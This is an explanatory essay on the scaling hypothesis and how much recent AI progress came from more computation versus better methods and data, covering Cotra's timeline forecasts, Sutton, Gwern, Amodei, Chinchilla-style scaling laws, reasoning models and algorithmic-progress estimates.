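Alexander thought that AI progress had already ruled out the short-horizon estimate, because models could do most tasks that take people seconds and were still not AGI. But Cotra's horizon is the wait for feedback during training, not the length of a task. Language models get feedback on every word they predict, yet they have learned to do work that takes people hours. Developers have since added training on longer tasks, so short-horizon training does not fully explain this ability.

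Cotra has moved her forecast earlier several times. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. Her reasons included a lower bar for what counts as transformative, more confidence in short-horizon training, and surprisingly fast progress.

In January 2026 she predicted that by the end of the year AI agents would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By March, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a new model was estimated to succeed half the time at tasks of about 12 hours, and she now expected agents to exceed 100 hours by December. She gave about a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research in 2026. In April she guessed in *Six milestones for AI automation* that within roughly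 four years AI systems would contribute more to AI research than people do.

By November she thought even this kind of forecast might underestimate the speed of AI progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra discussed evidence that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed, and wrote that this evidence implied much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected. As in 2020, she describes AI capabilities as the product of training compute and better algorithms, but she now bases her forecasts on what AI systems can do and how much they speed up research, rather than on the brain.

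## The scaling hypothesis in deep learning

Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a human-level system with the methods of 2020. Some machine-learning researchers were already betting on the scaling hypothesis, the idea that those methods, or similar ones, were good enough and that the main job was to make neural networks bigger.

The scaling hypothesis amounts to the sufficiency claim if it holds that bigger computers would produce AGI with no change to a network's architecture, data or training objective. The architecture is the plan of how the network's units connect and pass signals. The data are the examples it learns from. The training objective is the score that training tries to improve, such as how well the network predicts the next word. The claim is weaker if it relies on people continuing to improve these three things.

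### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that, across seventy years of AI research, general methods that use growing amounts of computation had outperformed methods that rely on human knowledge. Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for the results of its actions.

In chess, deep search beat programs designed to capture how people understand the game. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later. In the 1970s, the American defense research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Entries built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. Sutton concluded that "the only thing that matters in the long run is the leveraging of computation".

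That sentence amounts to the claim that more computation alone is enough only when it is read out of context, because the winners in Sutton's examples also had new methods. The Go programs learned which positions were good by playing against themselves, and Sutton wrote that in speech recognition, computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use". He wanted researchers to build methods that can make discoveries, chiefly search and learning, instead of programming in their own discoveries. He didn't assume a fixed architecture, dataset or objective.

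Even the networks he praised contain some human knowledge. He wrote that modern vision systems use little more than convolution, which applies the same small set of adjustable numbers at every position in an image. This greatly reduces how much the network has to learn, and it relies on the designers' knowledge that a cat looks much the same on the left of a picture as on the right. The essay also leaves out general methods that used a lot of computation and failed, such as de Garis's evolved networks.

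Sutton addressed the misreading in *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview. He said that researchers do need "fancy algorithms", provided that these scale with computation.

### Gwern on GPT-3

OpenAI's GPT-3, introduced in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2, but almost the same architecture. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next piece of text, yet it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern took this as evidence for what he called the strong scaling hypothesis. The hypothesis is that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behavior will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data.

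Here the architecture and objective stay fixed while the network, data and computation grow. Gwern contrasted this with a weak scaling hypothesis, which he attributed to DeepMind, in which researchers still have to invent the parts of a mind one at a time and computation helps them search for the right algorithms. Legg held this position in 2009, and it is a form of the pacing claim.

The strong version of the scaling hypothesis comes very close to the sufficiency claim, but only once someone has found the architecture. Gwern recalled that when he first encountered the idea in 2004, people had no general algorithms that they could simply give more computation. "We built the compute, and the algorithms did come," he wrote, and he named Moravec among the few who had expected it. This account of the field's history is another instance of the pacing claim.

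The scaling hypothesis requires an architecture that scales, and this condition matters more if such architectures are rare. Gwern thought that recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one piece at a time, would probably have worked too, and that the newer Transformer was mostly more efficient. If so, researchers didn't need much luck to find an architecture that scales. But nobody has spent as much on training a recurrent network as on the leading Transformers, so the comparison is largely untested at that size.

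### Amodei's list and de Freitas's tweet

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had written down a similar idea in 2017, when he worked at OpenAI. He called it the "Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" and described it in February 2026 to the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential*. He thinks that clever techniques matter little and that only about seven things matter a lot:

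- the amount of raw computation
- the quantity of data
- the quality and breadth of the data
- how long training lasts
- an objective that keeps giving the network something to improve
- two technical conditions that keep the numbers in the network stable as it grows

Computation is one of seven items on Amodei's list. He illustrated the importance of broad training data with OpenAI's first GPT models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction, and getting better at predicting it did little for other kinds of text. Models began to generalize only when GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet. Training GPT-1 on the same fiction with more computation would presumably not have had the same effect.

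In May 2022 DeepMind presented Gato, a single network that could do hundreds of tasks, from controlling a robot arm to writing captions. A columnist compared it to a games console with many separate games stored on it. Nando de Freitas, a research leader at DeepMind, replied "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" in a Twitter thread that The Next Web reprinted.

In the next sentence of the thread, he listed what he meant by scale: models that were bigger, safer, more efficient and faster, with smarter memory, more kinds of input and "innovative data". He added that research on these problems "is needed", and gave the example of S4, a new architecture for handling long sequences. Only the general approach of training large neural networks without adding rules for manipulating symbols stays fixed.

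Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of deep learning, defined the view he was attacking as the idea that AGI might come from larger scale "without fundamental new innovation". He admitted in his first reply that de Freitas knew bigger models alone would not be enough. People can disagree about whether an innovation, such as a new kind of memory, is "fundamental".

| | What grows | What stays fixed | What people still have to supply |
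|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton | Computation | Nothing in particular | Methods of search and learning that scale |
| Gwern's strong version | Network, data and computation | Architecture and objective | A first architecture that scales, and varied data |
| Amodei | Computation, data and training time | The general recipe | Broad data, a suitable objective and stable training |
| De Freitas | Networks and data | The use of large neural networks | Better memory, efficiency and data |

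### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a network's error to its scale. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, a 2022 paper, describes the relationship between scale and performance as often regular enough to state as a law. For a language model, the error, or loss, measures how improbable the model rates real text. It is calculated on tokens, which are words or parts of words. If the model gave a probability *p* to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. A probability of one quarter gives a loss of 1.39, and certainty gives zero.

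Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the first widely used scaling laws for language models in January 2020. They kept the Transformer architecture and training objective fixed while varying model size, the amount of training text and computation. The loss fell along a smooth curve, by about 11% for each tenfold increase in computation. They advised developers to put most of any extra computation into larger models.

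Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that this advice was wrong. They trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

L = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training text. The first term is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, since nobody can know exactly what a writer will say next. The second term is the penalty for a model of limited size, and the third is the penalty for limited data.

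DeepMind's researchers concluded that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much computation as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Their formula for loss gives 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, and Chinchilla did better on nearly every test. Almost all of the improvement came from a better division of computation between model size and data.

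The formula also shows what happens when computation grows and the data do not. Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* operations.

| Parameters (*N*) | Tokens (*D*) | Training computation (FLOP) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | 10¹² | 6 × 10²² | 2.03 |
| 10¹¹ | 10¹² | 6 × 10²³ | 1.94 |
| 10¹² | 10¹² | 6 × 10²⁴ | 1.90 |
| 10¹³ | 10¹² | 6 × 10²⁵ | 1.88 |
| Unlimited | 10¹² | Unlimited | 1.87 |
| 10¹¹ | 10¹³ | 6 × 10²⁴ | 1.86 |

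With a trillion tokens, the third term is 410.7/10^3.36, or about 0.18. However large the model becomes, its loss can't fall below 1.69 + 0.18 = 1.87. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens reaches a lower loss with a finite amount of computation.

Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed the data in 2024 and found that Hoffmann's team had fitted this formula badly. Their corrected version raises the first term to about 1.82 and the floor in the example to about 1.90. The exact numbers are unreliable, but any formula of this form has a floor.

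The supply of text is finite, which is a serious problem for the simplest form of the claim that more computation alone would be enough. Developers can partly get around this limit by training on the same text several times or by using computation to produce new data. But repetition soon stops helping, and somebody has to decide which new data are worth producing.

### From loss to abilities

Gwern also explained why predicting text might lead to general intelligence at all. A model that knows nothing needs 8 bits to specify each character. It then improves in stages:

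| Loss (bits per character) | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| About 5 | How often letters and spaces occur |
| 3 to 4 | Spelling, common words and punctuation |
| 2 to 3 | Which words tend to appear together |
| 1 to 2 | Sentences that sound human for a while |
| About 0.7 | As much as people know when they do the same task |

The later stages matter most, even though they change the loss least. In Gwern's example, a model has to continue a sentence about a woman named Janelle who ate ice cream "because she likes sweet things". If it guesses between "he" and "she" at random, it loses one bit, which is only 0.014 bits per character over the sentence's 73 characters, but any reader would notice the mistake. He argued that a model that predicted as well as a person in every such case would have to understand what a person understands.

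Gwern himself had doubts about this argument and compared it with AIXI. Perfect prediction may require understanding, but that doesn't show that training will achieve either with a feasible amount of text and computation.

A 2022 experiment gives a more direct reason for doubt. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues had people play the prediction game and found that they were consistently worse at it than even a small version of GPT-3, which was far less capable than a person at almost everything else. People in other experiments have reached lower losses with more time for each guess, so the comparison isn't exact. But a model can evidently predict better than people on average by being very good at the easy parts, while still failing where a person would have to think.

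A scaling law for the loss doesn't predict which abilities a model will have. On three-digit addition, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters were right less than 1% of the time, the version with 13 billion was right 8% of the time, and the full model was right 80% of the time. The loss fell smoothly over the same range. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* projected scores on each of several tests separately, from the results of eight model sizes, because the tests differ from the training task and nobody can calculate the scores from the law.

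Gwern calculated that a thousand times more computation than GPT-3's would lower the loss from 1.73 to 1.24. He wrote that he did not know what new abilities this would bring and knew of nobody who did. He also wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss of 3.3, but he seems to have mixed units, since GPT-2's figure is in bits and GPT-3's uses natural logarithms. In bits, GPT-3's loss is 2.5, only about a quarter lower than GPT-2's. If anything, this helps his case, since a smaller drop in loss came with the same jump in ability.

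In a 2022 follow-up, Gwern correctly wrote that "the curves have not bent", but the next large gains in reasoning did not come from the scaling those curves described.

### Practice and longer thinking

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It learned to do this through reinforcement learning. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, explained the basic procedure to Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025). The model gets a problem and takes thousands or even hundreds of thousands of steps to reach a solution. A grader scores the solution, and training uses that score to make every step that led to it more or less likely.

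The procedure uses a great deal of computation, because the model has to write a long attempt to learn a small amount. It also needs a model that sometimes succeeds. In a thousand attempts, a model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries will have about ten successes to learn from, while one that solves it once in a billion tries will almost certainly have none and learn nothing. Training a model to predict human text first makes it succeed often enough to start learning from practice.

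OpenAI's results on a 2024 mathematics contest for American high-school students give some idea of what each change contributed:

| Model and method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, an ordinary language model | 12% |
| o1, one attempt | 74% |
| o1, most common answer from 64 attempts | 83% |
| o1, best of 1,000 attempts as chosen by a scoring program | 93% |

The last three rows show the effect of using more computation when the model answers, though the final one also needed a program to choose the answer. The largest difference, between the first two rows, reflects a new training method, the extra computation for that training, and the extra computation for longer answers, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed. It seems very unlikely that GPT-4o would have caught up just by writing more, because nobody had trained it to notice its mistakes and start again.

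The training methods changed as well as the amount of computation. The objective changed from predicting what people write to getting the answer right. People also had to provide problems and ways to grade the answers, which is fairly easy in mathematics and programming but much harder for a novel or a plan for a mission to Mars. Sutskever said he had heard that every company had teams producing new training tasks.

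Amodei regards all this as the same hypothesis. His 2017 list allowed for objectives based on reaching a goal, and he told Patel that performance on many kinds of tasks rises steadily with the logarithm of training time, as it had with text. Sutskever said of the same work, "I wouldn't even call it scaling." Both descriptions are reasonable. Amodei's list was broad enough to include reinforcement learning, but that breadth makes his hypothesis weaker than the claim that computation alone is enough.

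Devvrit Khatri and colleagues, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), found that results level off at a ceiling as training continues. Most of the design choices they tested affected only how quickly a model approached its ceiling, but some training recipes had higher ceilings than others, and more computation could not make up for a recipe with a low one.

### Sutton and learning from experience

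Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, is now among the best-known critics of language models. In September 2025 he told Patel, in *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, that these models learn what a person would say, whereas an intelligent agent has to learn what will happen when it acts. He thinks they lack real goals and that they do not learn from surprises, because their parameters stop changing after training.

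Sutton expects his own "bitter lesson" to count against language models, and he predicted that systems that learn from their own experience would eventually overtake them. Language models use enormous computation, but they get their knowledge from people, and the internet is finite. He called them both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson when he spoke to Sequoia Capital, and he put fluent language at about a quarter of intelligence. His colleague Khurram Javed added that artificially generated data does not solve the problem, since human experts have to decide what to generate.

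Patel's main reply was that a model can begin with imitation and then learn from experience. In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, he compared human text to fossil fuels, which will run out but were not a dead end for civilization. The success of reinforcement learning on top of language models supports his argument. Amodei answered that models already adapt to new information within a long prompt. He granted that they need trillions of words, far more than a person does, and called this a real puzzle that probably doesn't matter.

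AI has since advanced rapidly in mathematics. Benjamin Todd reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. That month, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

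This doesn't refute Sutton, who had told Patel that mathematics was different because its rules are known and a system can plan with them. Software is a better test, since an agent that writes code has to find out how an unfamiliar system behaves. METR, an evaluation group, measures the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, based on how long they take a person. Todd reports that this length reached three hours in April 2026, eight months before most forecasters expected. Systems with fixed parameters can do much more than Sutton's criticism suggests. He is still right that most of them don't keep what they learn during use, although Javed mentioned that the coding tool Cursor regularly updates one of its models from users' behavior.

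### Sutskever's age of research

Sutskever's change of mind is more surprising because he had been one of the strongest believers in scale. Gwern quotes him as saying in 2019, "Give it the compute, give it the data, and it will do amazing things." In November 2025 he told Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research, "just with big computers". He did not think a hundred times more scale would transform everything.

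Sutskever's main reason was that models generalize much worse than people. He described two students of competitive programming. One practices for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, and the other practices for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks current models resemble the first student, which would explain why they can pass very hard tests and then reintroduce a bug they have just fixed.

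Some readers took Sutskever to mean that scaling was over. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reports that he corrected this three days after the interview. He wrote that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements without stalling, but that "something important" would still be missing.

The first half of that prediction has held up very well. In March 2025, Todd argued that progress would continue from larger text training, reinforcement learning, longer thinking and better software around the models. By October 2026 all four still worked, and his numerical forecasts had mostly been too low. The second half is harder to check because Sutskever has declined to say what the missing principle is. His remark about a hundredfold increase is also untested, since training runs growing at the recent rate of fivefold a year would take almost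 three years from the date of the interview to grow that much.

Sutskever is still adding computing power. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported that his company made a deal with Nvidia in July 2026 for access to its newest machines, which will increase the company's computing power about tenfold. The deal is consistent with what he said and illustrates the pacing claim, since he wants the computation for trying out ideas.

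### LeCun on errors and the physical world

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, said repeatedly in 2025 that scaling up language models would not be enough to reach human-level AI. He left Meta at the end of that year and founded AMI Labs to work on "world models", which learn to predict what will happen in a physical scene.

One of LeCun's arguments is that text is too poor a source for learning how the world works. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the two million fibers of the optic nerves each carry one byte a second, the child has received about 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data, roughly as much as all the text used to train a large language model. But people blind from birth become just as intelligent without this visual data. They do learn by touching things and moving around, so the example weakens his point about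 the quantity of data more than his point about text.

His other argument is that errors accumulate. Suppose each token has a small chance *e* of taking an answer off course, and the model can't recover. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then (1 − *e*)^*n*. With an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens is right 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens almost never. A larger model might have a lower error rate, but it would still fail at long enough tasks.

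Results from 2026 are strong evidence against LeCun's formula. If a model writes 100,000 tokens during a task and succeeds 80% of the time, the formula implies an error rate of about two in a million per token. It is far more likely that models make mistakes much more often than that and correct them, a behavior that reinforcement learning rewards. The formula fairly described models that could only continue their own text, but it fails for models that check their work. Developers produced those models with a new training method, rather than by increasing size alone.

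Mathematics and programming are less relevant to his claim about the physical world, because text describes both of them unusually well.

In 2022 Marcus made a similar prediction that is easier to check. He suggested that performance on some important tasks might not improve with scale, and pointed to a test of implied meaning. For example, someone who answers "I wore gloves" when asked whether they left fingerprints means no. The best model at the time scored 80.6%. Laura Ruis and colleagues, who had designed the test, later reported that GPT-4 matched the average person when it reasoned step by step. They also found that performance depended heavily on how developers had fine-tuned a model. Marcus was therefore wrong about this task, but he had some reason to doubt that size was enough.

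### The AAAI survey

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published a panel report on the future of AI research. In the report's survey of 475 people, most of them academics, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

This survey result is good evidence that most of these respondents rejected something close to the sufficiency claim, though people often cite it as proof that experts reject the scaling hypothesis. The respondents' view of Amodei's version is much less clear, because the question did not define "current approaches". Someone who expected reinforcement learning and longer reasoning to lead to AGI could have answered either way, depending on whether they counted those methods as current.

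For the same reason, the achievements of 2026 can't show that the majority was wrong. The systems responsible combined more computation with methods that were new or still developing when the panel reported. Those achievements are still a reason to put less weight on researchers' expectations in general. In a different survey cited by Todd, from December 2024, more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve an open problem of Millennium Prize difficulty, and their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published its solution to the fluid-flow problem less than two years after the survey.

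## How much recent progress came from more computation

Several groups of researchers have tried to estimate how much of recent AI progress came from more computation and how much from better methods. They measure the improvement in methods, called algorithmic progress, by how much less computation is needed to get the same result. For example, if one year's methods need 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model to a given level of error and the next year's need half as much, methods have become twice as efficient.

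### Fifty million times more computation

OpenAI used about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations to train GPT-1 in 2018. GPT-6 Astra took about fifty million times as many, according to New York Times figures cited by Parekh. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10²⁶ operations in training. On current trends, about 30 models would have passed that threshold by the start of 2027.

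Most of the 10,000-fold increase came from developers spending more, as the cost of training rose about 3.5-fold a year. Falling prices, which Moravec and Kurzweil expected to be the main reason AI would get more computation, explain only a small part of it. The performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen by 49% a year since 2023, and six years at that rate would multiply what a fixed budget buys by about 11.

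The models with the most training compute are not always the best. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model. Anthropic gives a figure of 10²⁶ FLOP or less for most of its 2026 models. According to backslashN, this figure includes reinforcement learning and covers some models that advanced the state of the art. A reply points out that the company's largest models may have used more.

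### An estimate from 231 language models

The best-known attempt to separate the effect of better methods from that of more computation is *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They collected the errors of 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard text sources, Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank. They then fitted a scaling law with an extra term for time, which treats a newer model as if it were larger and trained on more text than it really was.

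Training compute is proportional to a model's size multiplied by the amount of text it trains on, so savings in the two multiply. If better methods halved both the model size and the amount of text needed every 16 months, the compute needed would halve every 8 months. The actual fit gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

Ho and colleagues calculated that at about this rate, methods became 22,000 times as efficient between 2014 and 2023, while the computation used for training grew about a millionfold. Computation therefore grew by 6 factors of ten and the efficiency of methods by about 4.3, so by this measure computation accounts for 58% of the progress.

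Ho and colleagues also compared specific pairs of models and found that scaling accounted for a larger share of the improvement, 60% to 95%. Between a 2016 LSTM, a recurrent network with a built-in memory, and GPT-3, larger size accounts for 64% of the improvement, more text for 25% and better methods for 11%. They count the extra text as part of scaling up computation. That is reasonable for their purpose, but a faster computer can only process the extra text, and somebody still has to supply it.

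The estimate has serious weaknesses. Newer models usually had better methods and more computation, so their effects are hard to separate, and no pair of models in the data directly shows even a 10,000-fold gain. The fit also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this could badly bias the result and that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

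### Methods that need large computers

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain. The researchers trained small Transformers, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more computation the network needed to reach the same error. Most improvements saved less than half the computation. Even when the researchers included estimates from other research for methods they did not test, the total gain at this scale was below 100-fold.

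They then trained Transformers and LSTMs of several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. To reach a fairly high error, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the Transformer. To reach a lower error, it needed 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues extended the two curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM:

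| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7-fold |
| All the other improvements they counted | 2.6-fold |

The first two changes, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the gain, measured logarithmically. On this view, using one old idea on larger and larger computers produced much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady supply of new ideas.

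This makes it hard to say what share of progress belongs to computation. Suppose an old method scores 10 points on a small computer and 20 on a large one, while a new method scores 15 and 60. Changing both the method and the computer adds 50 points. If the team changes the computer first, the computer adds 10 points and the method adds 40. If it changes the method first, the method adds 5 and the computer adds 45. Ho and colleagues averaged over every possible order, which would give the computer 27.5 of the 50 points. That is a fair convention, but 35 of those 50 points exist only because the team made both changes.

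The rate of algorithmic progress also depends on which algorithm is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger Transformers that save computation by using only part of the network for each token. Their efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it doesn't grow relative to ordinary Transformers, because they are always about twice as efficient as those.

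The main reason to doubt the 3,360-fold figure is that it extrapolates from measurements of small networks by about five orders of magnitude. Few people have tried to scale LSTMs, and careful tuning might make them improve faster with size. The finding that the Transformer's advantage grows is more reliable than the estimate of how large that advantage was in 2023.

If the finding is right, it supports the pacing claim for a reason Moravec would have recognized. A method whose advantage appears only at large scale can look unimpressive on a small computer, so researchers without a large one may discard it. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computation would make such methods harder to discover and to use.

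### Better data

Neither of these studies separates the effects of better methods from those of better training data. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data accounts for most of the gains. Developers used to train models on lightly filtered web pages. They now filter and rewrite the text, and add material that other models wrote for particular tasks.

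Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author, Han, tested this in September 2026 in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They trained small models on combinations of publicly available training recipes and text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, a later open model. The 2019 text consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, while the 2025 text came from a much broader search of the web, filtered by a program that predicts which pages help a model learn. Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy tests because errors on different collections of text are not comparable.

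At 10¹⁹ FLOP of training, switching from 2019 data to 2025 data helped as much as a 12-fold increase in computation. Switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe helped only as much as a 3.7-fold increase. The measured combined gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, which is less than the 44-fold gain that multiplying the two would give.

Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models mattered little. Many changes to the recipe let developers train very large networks without training becoming unstable or running out of memory, a benefit that a small experiment doesn't measure. Better filtering may also help small models more than large ones, which have room to learn from poorer text. Patel and Han's largest runs used about a hundred-millionth of GPT-6 Astra's computation, so the experiment is weak evidence about the ratio at that scale.

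### Newer estimates

Anson Ho now guesses that the computation needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Unlike his 2024 paper, this estimate includes reinforcement learning and other training done after a model learns to predict text. In one of his examples, OpenAI used about the same amount of computation to train GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, a small model released in 2025, but the newer model did much better on a broad test of knowledge. The difference implies that the computation needed fell two- to fivefold a year.

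MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate, a gain of 16- to 60-fold a year, measured by how quickly developers match an existing level of ability with less computation. A reader on LessWrong objected that the result depends on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of computation to make up for inefficient methods. Catching up with an inefficient model is easy, so this figure is a poor guide to how fast the best methods improve.

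The last column below gives computation's share of progress on a logarithmic scale, assuming the computation used in training runs grows fivefold a year.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly gain in efficiency | Share for computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Easy tests, small models, 2019–2025 | 1.6-fold | 78% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Error in predicting text, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | 68% |
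| Ho and colleagues | Error in predicting text, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 61% |
| Epoch AI | A judgment that covers all stages of training | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 41% (70% to 29%) |
| MIRI | Matching an existing level of ability | 16- to 60-fold | 37% to 28% |

These estimates measure different things, so their average would mean little. Those that give computation the largest shares leave out reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay from 2026, includes a guess that algorithmic progress accounts for perhaps 60% or 80% of the total, which leaves the rest for training compute and spending on data. I think computation's share since 2024 has probably been smaller than the 60% to 95% that Ho and colleagues reported for earlier models, but there is too little public data on reinforcement learning to calculate it well.

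In November 2026 OpenAI released new evidence about pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers' other techniques mostly harness the intelligence that comes from this stage. It reports the prediction errors of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that the error has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025.

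More computation is unlikely to explain all of this. If fivefold growth in computation a year produced the earlier rate, and each fivefold increase lowers the error by the same amount, computation would have to grow 5⁷-fold, or about 78,000-fold, a year to lower the error seven times as fast. OpenAI's runs may have grown more slowly than fivefold a year before 2026, in which case the required growth would be smaller. The errors alone do not show how much of the improvement came from computation, methods or data.

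The error also does not reflect improvements made after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that among models that anyone can download and that predict text equally well, scores on a general index of ability still rise about half as fast as the best scores do. Roughly half the recent progress of downloadable models may therefore come from what developers do after the first stage, though this work can also use a lot of computation.

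### The falling price of the same score

The cost of using AI has fallen even faster than the cost of chips. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling by a factor of about 13 a year. In November, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of the earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task.

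Cheaper hardware can explain only a little of this. If chips give 49% more performance per dollar each year, they would cut the cost of the same work by a factor of 1.49, and something else must explain the remaining factor of 8.7. On a logarithmic scale, hardware's share is about 16%. GPT-6.2 Sol has a 6.7-fold cost advantage, and even half a year of chip progress would contribute a factor of only about 1.2.

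Not all of the remaining fall in price comes from better algorithms, because prices also depend on competition and profit margins. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. The paper then looked only at open models, to reduce the effect of competition, and divided by the fall in hardware prices. This left about threefold a year for better algorithms.

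*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares the figure from *The Price of Progress* with the estimate by Ho and colleagues and Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year. The three imply halving times of 7½, 8 and 6 months, respectively. The close match is weaker evidence than it seems, because *The Price of Progress* measures the cost of running a model, while Ho and colleagues measure the computation needed to train one.

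Developers can also lower the cost of running a model by spending more on training it. Patel and Han write that leading models are trained on up to 100 times as much text as would make the best use of their training compute. This lets a smaller model perform as well as a larger one, and the smaller model is cheaper to run. A falling price per answer can therefore partly result from more computation in training.

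### Old methods on new computers, and the reverse

The share of past progress that came from more computation cannot settle whether computation is sufficient for AGI. Even if computation accounted for 95% of progress, the other 5% might include an invention without which the extra computation would have achieved little. An old method might also still reach AGI on an enormous computer, even if computation accounted for only 5% of past progress.

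Yudkowsky's objection to Cotra's model applies here too, because the usual measure assumes that an old method would match a new one with enough computation. That is plausible for small reductions in error when predicting text, but nobody has shown that any amount of computation would let a method from 2012 carry out a long software project.

A more informative test keeps the methods and changes the computer, or the reverse. Johannes Fichte and colleagues did both in 2020 with SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true. According to Ho and colleagues, solvers from 2019 on a computer from 1999 solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s on a computer from 2019, so twenty years of better methods helped about as much as twenty years of better hardware. But both sets of solvers worked on the same kind of problem, and the old ones could already solve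 some cases.

Gundlach and colleagues' LSTM is the closest equivalent for language because they chose a design that would have been available in 2012. They extrapolate that an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP would predict text only as well as a modern network trained with 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about a fifth of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-1.

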